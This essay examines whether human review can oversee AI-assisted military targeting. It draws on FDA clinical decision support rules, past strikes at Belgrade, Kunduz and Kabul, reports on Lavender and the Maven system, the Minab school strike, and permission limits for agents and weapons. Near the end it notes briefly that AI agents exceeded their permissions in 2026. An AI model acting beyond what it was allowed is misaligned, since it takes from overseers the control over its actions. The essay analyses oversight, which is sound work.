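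A study in Nigeria raises doubts about judging clinical decision support from written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft care plans and then revise them after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed mixed effects.

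The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They had less training than a doctor, and many of the patients had problems outside their usual work. Still, AI feedback can make a record more coherent without making it more accurate, which could mislead an investigator who judges a strike only from the targeting file.

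Penda's experience suggests that armed forces could use AI to check targets that people have already proposed, for example by searching for signs of a school that staff had missed. Staff would still have to take the AI's objections seriously, which Penda's clinicians often did not do without coaching.

### Can the clinician review the basis?

US law turns the quality of human review into a regulatory question. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, but Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which products qualify, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) provides a transcript. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

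- it does not analyse medical images or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decision instead of directing it;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed, and that the software point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours may not.

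The January 2026 guidance loosened the rules in other respects. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says it allows more products onto the market without advance review. The FDA kept its position on urgent decisions, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency did not define when a decision is time-critical.

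When software fails the test, the FDA oversees it as a device, rather than banning it or relying on the clinician to catch its errors. If armed forces applied the same logic, a system that finds targets in live video for urgent decisions would need its own proof of safety, which a commander's approval could not replace. The case for relying on human review might be stronger for an agent that has days to help plan an attack on a depot, if staff could inspect the original evidence.

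The FDA's test is whether the software gives clinicians what they need to review a recommendation, but the FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to check that this works. This is a weakness, because Chanda's physicians had the sources in front of them and still gave up correct answers. A stricter test would measure how many planted errors reviewers catch.

### What medicine has that war often lacks

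Patients usually help clinicians find out what is wrong. They describe their symptoms, agree to tests and come back if they get worse, and Penda phones them after eight days to ask how they are. People under surveillance for a possible strike cannot correct mistakes in the information held about them, and those who are fighting have reason to hide. An enemy may also plant decoys to fool a targeting agent, which is not a risk with a sepsis model.

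Hospitals can also check the software against patient outcomes, although the outcome data are imperfect. The sepsis definition in the 2026 Epic study requires cultures and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. A military may have far less outcome data after a strike.

Randomised trials are the hardest part to transfer to military use, since no force could ethically strike people at random to measure its error rate. A force could instead randomise exercises, giving only some staffs an agent's advice. The agent could run silently for the others, as AI Consult did for Penda's clinicians without access, so that evaluators could compare what it would have advised with what the staff did. The organisers of an exercise know the right answers because they wrote the scenario, but they can plant only the errors they have thought of.

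## How do armed forces review a strike, and how has that review failed?

US forces check a planned target in more ways than most companies check an agent's work. Lawyers advise, and a named commander is responsible for the result. These checks have been better at limiting the damage around a target than at showing that it is the right target. In Belgrade in 1999, Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, US weapons hit what their crews aimed at, but someone had mistaken an embassy, a hospital and an aid worker's car for military targets. All three strikes happened before armed forces used language models in targeting.

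### From a suspicion to a strike

In a targeting review, a military checks the target's identity, the strike's legality and the expected civilian harm before it strikes. Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town, 150 metres from a clinic, holds rockets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition that predates a May 2026 revision, describes how such a warehouse would become a target.

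Analysts first work out what the warehouse does for the enemy and what an attack on it would achieve. During vetting, specialists from the wider intelligence agencies then check whether the evidence is accurate. During validation, staff ask whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's objectives, and what would happen if they left the warehouse alone. They keep asking until the strike takes place or they drop the target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) publicized a Pentagon manual that warns in bold type that carelessness at this stage can damage the United States and its allies strategically.

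Staff also check the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and embassies. They compile it separately from the list of possible targets, and an attack on any site on it needs national-level approval. A clinic may lose its protection if fighters turn it into a barracks, but a hospital does not lose its protection merely because someone puts an anti-aircraft gun there. Forces may still attack the gun if they minimize the effects on the hospital. A separate list covers valid targets with restrictions, such as a ban on daytime strikes.

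Someone must also use the object's appearance, electronic signals or other evidence to confirm that it is what the staff think it is. The military calls this positive identification.

Collateral damage estimation then predicts the harm to civilians and protected sites nearby. In the version set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), since replaced, analysts work through up to five levels and can stop once the estimated risk is low:

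1. They draw a wide hazard area around the target and look for civilians or protected sites inside it.
2. They check whether the general type of weapon suits the size of the target.
3. They look for a particular warhead, fuse and method of delivery that would shrink the hazard area.
4. They refine the estimate using details such as how solidly the nearby buildings are built.
5. If harm still looks likely, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure at different times of day.

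At the third level, using a smaller bomb on the warehouse might put the clinic outside the hazard area. If no weapon would do that, the analysts estimate casualties, and the decision may go to a more senior commander.

This method assumes the target has been correctly identified, so even a perfect estimate of the blast around the warehouse would not reveal that the building stored grain. The 2009 instruction also states that the method cannot account for people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers.

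For some campaigns, the US military set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to get a superior's approval. US doctrine dropped these cut-offs in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that they had at least forced commanders to discuss how many deaths were acceptable. The defence department says its estimates are rigorous and that it updates its method with evidence from actual strikes.

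Military lawyers advise throughout, mainly on three duties in the law of war:

- **Distinction:** attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Feasible precautions:** do what is practical to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

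The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. A strike can therefore kill the wrong people without breaking the law, and a lawyer's approval does not guarantee that the target is correct.

The commander of the whole operation approves a prioritised list of targets, and especially sensitive ones go to national authorities. Authority to attack then normally passes to the crews, whose units should check the coordinates again. After the strike, assessors judge whether it had the intended effect. They can judge this without knowing who was in the building, and destroying the wrong building can look like a success from the air.

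### When there are only minutes

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalled planners telling him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports his complaint along with the question of how many people died "because we didn't take them out that night".

The military calls a strike "dynamic" if staff identify the target too late to include it in the day's plan. They still have to find it, confirm what it is, track it, choose a weapon and get approval. The U.S. Air Force says dynamic strikes differ from planned ones in the timing of these steps, not their substance. But it also says staff may have to finish within minutes, and it recommends doing steps at the same time.

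Review changes more in a dynamic strike than the doctrine implies. A planned target passes through several teams, and an analyst who doubts the evidence can ask for more satellite images. In a dynamic strike, an armed drone may use the same camera to find, identify and attack a vehicle, without lengthy coordination. If the picture is misleading, each step repeats the mistake. A scenario in The Cove gives a commander 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a legal officer 30 seconds to advise. The legal officer can apply the rules to the facts on the screen but has little chance to question those facts.

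### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, adds rules for weapons with autonomous functions. They must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, information the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 needed.

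Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires a new review. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt. The exemption also covers supervised systems, such as missile defences, that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets.

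The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets no minimum time for review or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It also applies only to weapons, so an agent that only prepares a list of targets may fall outside it. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

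Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, since a crew intercepting a missile can't deliberate the way a staff planning a raid can, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, and the department does not seem to have published a new version.

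Britain and NATO use similar language. The Cove reports that British military policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while a broader British document refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO's phrase closely follows one of the Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces. The British wording puts more emphasis on human involvement and NATO's on accountability, but neither specifies what a reviewer must know before approving a strike.

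### More checks and worse evidence

Someone who thinks commercial oversight is too weak for lethal use could reasonably argue that armed forces already have a stronger process. Targeting review has separate teams, a named commander and legal duties that apply even when staff are in a hurry. A programmer who approves an agent's command usually decides alone, in seconds, and may have nobody to answer to if it goes wrong.

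Strike reviewers also have a harder problem, because the enemy tries to deceive them and the military may never learn that a strike was wrong. The official accounts of the strikes in Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul are valuable partly because such detailed accounts are rare.

### Belgrade, 1999: a check against the same mistake

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the nearby headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had proposed that target, and its director, George Tenet, explained the error to Congress that July.

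CIA officers had the arms agency's correct street address but not its exact location. They estimated the location from house numbers on nearby streets, a method meant for navigating on the ground, and arrived at the embassy's location instead.

Reviewers then checked the site against military and intelligence databases, which should have shown that the building was protected. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases had its new location. Later checks compared the coordinates with records that came from the original analysis, so a match was not independent confirmation. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and told military colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

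The bombing of the Chinese embassy was a planned strike with time for several reviews, so haste does not explain it. Bad data caused the error, and the reviews missed it because of a shared-cause failure. Tenet told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but that it had suffered as staff were spread thin. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* recalled his testimony after early findings blamed outdated data for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. China never accepted that the embassy bombing was an accident.

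Anyone who had visited the new embassy could have corrected the mistake. The U.S. Air Force still advises that staff who choose targets and staff who direct sensors use the same database to save time, but one wrong entry can then mislead both groups.

### Kunduz, 2015: a list the crew did not have

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity had given US forces the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, explained why the listing did not prevent the attack.

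The crew had taken off early for an urgent mission, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A communications link then failed, so headquarters could not send the list or see the aircraft's video. Afghan forces wanted the Americans to strike a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The crew had moved the gunship away from the city because they believed someone had fired a missile at it, and from that distance the coordinates they received led their sensors to an empty field. They looked for a building that matched the spoken description and settled on the hospital.

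The crew and their headquarters had chances to notice the mistake. When the gunship moved closer, its sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the one they had picked. They saw no hostile activity at the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent the building's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not realize the hospital was on it. Médecins Sans Frontières phoned the military about ten minutes into the attack, which lasted about half an hour.

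The crew left without the list because they were rushed, so they lacked the check most likely to save the hospital. They then showed confirmation bias, clinging to their first identification despite evidence against it. The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments. The charity wanted an independent inquiry instead of one by the military that had carried out the attack.

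Kunduz also provides one of the better arguments for automation. Software can easily compare coordinates with a list, and an alarm at headquarters in the last minute might have prevented the attack.

### Kabul, 2021: eight hours of watching

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, the same model and colour as Ahmadi's car.

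Analysts followed his car for about eight hours. They saw him visit a building they considered suspicious, carry a bag and load containers. They thought the containers held explosives, but the containers probably held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed a combination of errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

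The people in charge checked for civilians and believed that the courtyard where Ahmadi had parked was clear. Said found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but he added that the child was easy to miss in real time and that he was looking with hindsight.

The staff were under pressure because they feared an imminent attack, but they had eight hours, far longer than most dynamic strikes allow. The time helped little because analysts kept interpreting what they saw to fit what they already believed. A man loading containers into a car looks much the same whether they hold water or explosives. Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view.

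The military at first defended the strike, but admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had visited the house and spoken to Ahmadi's family and colleagues. Where reporters cannot go, such an error might stay recorded as a success.

### What the review was good at

In all three strikes, the weapons worked, and the main error was about who or what was at the target, not how far the blast would spread. These cases show where targeting review was weak, but they are famous failures, so they can't show how often it failed or how many bad strikes it stopped.

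Before AI sped it up, the review was best suited to planned attacks on fixed, well-identified sites. Staff could then choose a smaller weapon or a time when fewer people were nearby, and a lawyer or senior commander had time to object. The review was least reliable when a single source determined the target, such as a database in Belgrade, a spoken description in Kunduz or a drone's camera in Kabul. Another approval would have added little in any of these cases. For Belgrade, reviewers needed information from outside the databases; for Kunduz, they needed the no-strike list at the moment of firing; and for Kabul, they needed someone to argue that the driver was innocent.

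AI might supply some of that. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir engineers have demonstrated software that combines data from several sources to show whether civilians are in or near a proposed target. Such software could have helped in Belgrade only if one of its sources had the embassy's new address.

The Pentagon tried to learn from such failures. Its civilian harm plan of August 2022 had 11 objectives, including reducing the misidentification of targets, better understanding the civilian surroundings and standardizing data collection on harm (The Intercept, 2022). The plan also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study how to prevent civilian deaths.

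The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the revised targeting doctrine of 1 May adds requirements on civilian harm. Fewer specialists remain to help carry them out. The Department of War (2026) acknowledges that the center had nine staff left by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and that the department had cut or ended related posts and programmes across its organisation, although some commands kept part of theirs. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 the department approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in choosing targets.

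## What happened when AI sped up target selection in Gaza and Iran?

In Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul, people picked the wrong targets without help from AI. Since then, reporters have described software helping to pick targets in Israel's war in Gaza and the US war on Iran. The best-documented failure is the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake began with a database entry that was years out of date. How much AI contributed is still in dispute, partly because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

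### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants and had marked up to 37,000 as suspects. The army had checked a sample and found that about 10% of the marks were wrong, but used the list anyway. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

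The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine every target independently. The records that would confirm or refute this account are not public.

If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a wrongly marked woman, but not a male civilian whose phone habits resembled a militant's. Even a perfectly attentive officer would have missed most of these errors, because the check didn't test whether the man was a militant.

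### What Maven does

The US counterpart, the Maven Smart System, is a much broader tool that combines video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. It is the main product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using the system to draw on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, staff had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

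Computer-vision models label the objects in Maven's images, while a language model handles mostly text. The language model can summarise documents, answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Palantir's software also includes Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants that can use their organisation's information and tools. When the Iran war began, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, then the only leading model that Maven could use on classified networks.

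In a series of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. But a smaller staff includes fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands.

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what had been possible before. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the stronger claim that Claude "suggested" roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS's wording is safer because "help" could mean anything from ranking targets to working out which aircraft had enough fuel. However, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

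A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Just Security asks how much scrutiny anyone could realistically apply at that pace. The average doesn't show how much scrutiny each target received, because many teams work in parallel and planners choose fixed targets long before a war. But if the number of strikes rises tenfold, the share of wrong targets has to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong strikes the same.

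### How a school stayed on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in a compound that had once belonged entirely to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Associated Press reconstructed the school's history in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The building was fenced off from the base and turned into a school more than a decade before the war. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority.

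The change was visible in satellite images, which showed new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings that Reuters found.

US targeting staff nonetheless worked from a record that described a military facility. The record was in MIDB, a 1980s database that still depends heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

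In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders who later approved the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated the database. A US official also told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

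The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were also seven years old. If the site was converted into a school more than a decade ago, those images probably showed the school. Newer images would have helped, but someone also needed to check the old ones for signs of civilian use.

The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard, but it was out of date too. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, said this was well known when he worked there. The center had been updating the list until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

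### From the warnings to the strike

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Two of his sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the Minab school.

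Staff could also have sent the target for vetting, which US doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has publicly established whether Central Command vetted the target.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's review said Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day. The software had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

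As far as anyone outside the military can tell, a person then approved the strike. Pentagon officials say commanders make all such decisions, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was his own judgment and not a finding from the investigation.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a school day in Iran, and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was coming.

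The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the strike on the school at about 10:45, while witnesses and Iranian reports collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, put it between about 11:15 and 11:30. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school.

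### How many people died

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The UN mission gives the same figures. In April, an Iranian prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including a six-month-old foetus, after DNA tests on remains that rescuers could not recognise.

Earlier reports gave higher death tolls. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, which Airwars uses as the upper end of its range. In March, Michigan Public carried a report of at least 165 deaths, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Cohen's article cites Iranian state media for a total of 182, including 168 children and 14 adults. The count of named victims is the most reliable minimum, because Airwars matched victims to families and checked the government's list against independent sources.

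Establishing even this much took months. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and victims' families feared punishment for speaking. Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the families for propaganda. Anyone trying to measure a targeting system's errors from public reports would face these obstacles at every site. Investigators kept working on this case because 123 children had died, and they would usually have less reason to persist elsewhere.

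### Humans, AI or both?

Eighteen days after the strike, Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the US military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed target that would have come from a list compiled over decades. By this account, analysts had missed the changes in the images or failed to record them where they mattered. An AI that compared old and new pictures, or even a simple internet search, might have found the school.

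Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. It also traced the error to people and an old record, but added that the software had proposed the site and that staff had trusted the software too readily. Bloomberg's sources took part in the internal review, whereas some of Semafor's described what would normally happen to a target of this kind. Bloomberg's account is therefore stronger evidence on whether Maven was involved, although its sources were also anonymous and nobody outside the government can check their claims against the review.

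The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Maven recommended the school as a target because the database already listed the site as military, not because it discovered the school and mistook it for a barracks. Semafor's sources may well be right that AI could have spotted the mistake, but someone would have had to use it to question the record. Staff apparently used it to get through the records faster.

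Researchers on automation bias would expect this, but there is little public evidence for it. Bloomberg's sources described overconfidence among "some" staff but did not say, in the accounts available, that the person who approved this target was one of them. CNN's account instead points to a deliberate decision by senior commanders who knew the intelligence was old. Training people to trust software less would not have prevented such a decision.

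Speed also has a reasonable defence. If Cukor is right that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data, the hours Maven saved had not been spent on careful checking. The Belgrade planners had plenty of time and still bombed an embassy. But the Pentagon could have spent the saved time on verification, and it seems to have used it to strike more targets instead.

Other explanations go back further. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before becoming the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the job. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike followed naturally from the cuts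 to civilian protection staff and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

### The investigations

The US military knew within a week that it was probably responsible. Cohen reports that the military's first two rounds of damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit the intended target, pointed to a US strike. Analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third round, but nobody had ordered one by early July. A US official said the formal investigation was meant to replace the third round, while one of Cohen's sources said the military could have done both at once.

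An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. Central Command kept them, and the official told Cohen it needed to look further into failures going back years. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, although it had admitted its mistake in the 2021 Kabul strike in under three weeks.

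In September, the UN mission published its own finding that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that US forces had acted with "recklessness". The mission argued that the forces had aimed at a building without verifying what it was, so it did not need to show that anyone knew children were inside.

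The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN statement described the crime as an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as calling it an attack on a civilian object. The findings are not legally binding. The White House dismissed them, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

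### What Central Command changed

Central Command responded by using more AI, this time to check targets. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a Yeshiva World article based on Bloomberg's coverage, reports that the command worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and must do more to review and refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

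These changes address the failure better than requiring another signature would. A business listing or a recent photograph doesn't depend on MIDB, so it can reveal a mistake there. Software could search the web for every building on a list much faster than people could. Some targeting experts had suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software check targets against services such as Google Maps and that a person examine any mismatch.

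The new checks still have limits. Maven cannot correct the official database, so an analyst who flags a school may leave the wrong entry in place for the next user. Public information is also patchy in a country that shuts down its internet, and an enemy could plant false listings to protect a real base. The greater danger is that staff treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military, an error of omission like those in Skitka's experiments.

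Central Command has published no figures on how often the upgraded system catches a planted or known error. One test would be to give it old records of buildings that have since become schools and clinics, mixed with records of real military sites, and count how many of the outdated records it flags. The test should also count how many flags staff act on, because the February warnings worked but commanders went ahead despite them.

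### What each safeguard could have caught

Human review could have stopped the strike if a reviewer had seen more than the record. A current image, the 2019 note or a civilian-harm specialist's assessment might each have been enough. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for computer comparison with older images. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab, and a reviewer who had only the old file would have had little reason to. More reviewers with the same file would have made almost no difference, as in Belgrade.

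Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* appears to be the notice for that hearing. It lists witnesses from organizations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and includes Abraham's Lavender article in the record. Minab supports the witnesses' warning, but the alerts gave senior people a reason to stop, so part of the failure was what they chose to do with the information they had.

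That choice may have been harder than it looks in hindsight. CNN's sources said intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, which suggests the alerts covered many sites, not just the school. Commanders who obeyed every alert might have had to delay much of the opening attack. But they could have struck the recently verified targets first. A fixed building is usually still there a week later, so waiting for a new photograph would often have made little difference.

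A permission limit could have kept that decision from being made in a rush. The target-development platform could have blocked any fixed site that nobody had verified within a set period, unless a named senior officer gave a reason for an exception. CNN's account suggests that the platform had the information to enforce such a rule but only displayed a warning. The no-strike list would also have worked as a limit, but only if the school had been on it. The restrictions that Anthropic fought to keep in its Pentagon contract would not have helped, because they covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in Minab a person apparently gave the order.

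The analyst's 2019 note shows that a log can do little by itself. The analyst recorded the change years before it mattered, but in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it. After the strike, investigators could use logs to establish which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and how long each reviewer looked at the target. Logs could also protect people in the next building on the target list, if staff learned from them quickly. Cohen's sources said that Central Command instead restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, while the war continued and other commanders could have used the lessons.

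Several basic facts remain unknown to the public. In a March letter to Hegseth about the use of AI in Iran, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he didn't have enough detail to say whether a person always approved strikes. There is also no public evidence that Claude handled the Minab file. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

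The most important missing number is how many other first-day targets had equally old records. Reporters, human rights groups and a UN inquiry investigated Minab because so many children died there. If another old record had led a missile to an empty warehouse, probably nobody would have investigated. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike on the first day that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, but Central Command denies responsibility.

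## Can permission limits confine a lethal system?

Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon's software warned staff about old intelligence but let them proceed. A permission limit would have blocked them, because software or hardware enforces it whether or not anyone is paying attention. Such limits work best when a machine can check the rule, as with a boundary on a map or an expiry time. They are much weaker when the rule depends on who a person is or whether a strike is worth the deaths it will cause. They can also fail to block a series of permitted steps that leads to a forbidden result.

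### From file permissions to weapon limits

Engineers use allow lists and deny lists to give an agent only the access its task needs. An allow list specifies what the agent may do and blocks everything else, while a deny list specifies what it may not do and permits everything else. The difference matters most for actions nobody anticipated, because a deny list permits them even if they are harmful, while an allow list blocks them all, including harmless ones.

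Commercial coding agents combine the two. Yan describes how Claude Code's "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules can cover particular commands, folders or websites. In Yan's own prototype, the strictest applicable rule takes effect, and the software asks the user if no rule applies. Isolating the agent in a sandbox limits the damage when a rule fails, unless the sandbox itself has a flaw. These safeguards are not foolproof, and AI agents exceeded their permissions during 2026.

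Armed forces use both an allow list of targets a commander has approved and a deny list, called the no-strike list. The school in Minab was wrongly on the allow list and missing from the no-strike list, so neither protected it. A list also works only if it is available, and the gunship over Kunduz flew without one on board.

Other military limits apply to the weapon. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy rocket launchers in a valley. An area limit confines the drone's attacks to a box on the map, and a time limit ends its authority to attack after two hours. A target-class limit lets it attack only objects that its software recognises as launchers. A weapon lock stops the drone from firing until a person releases the lock.

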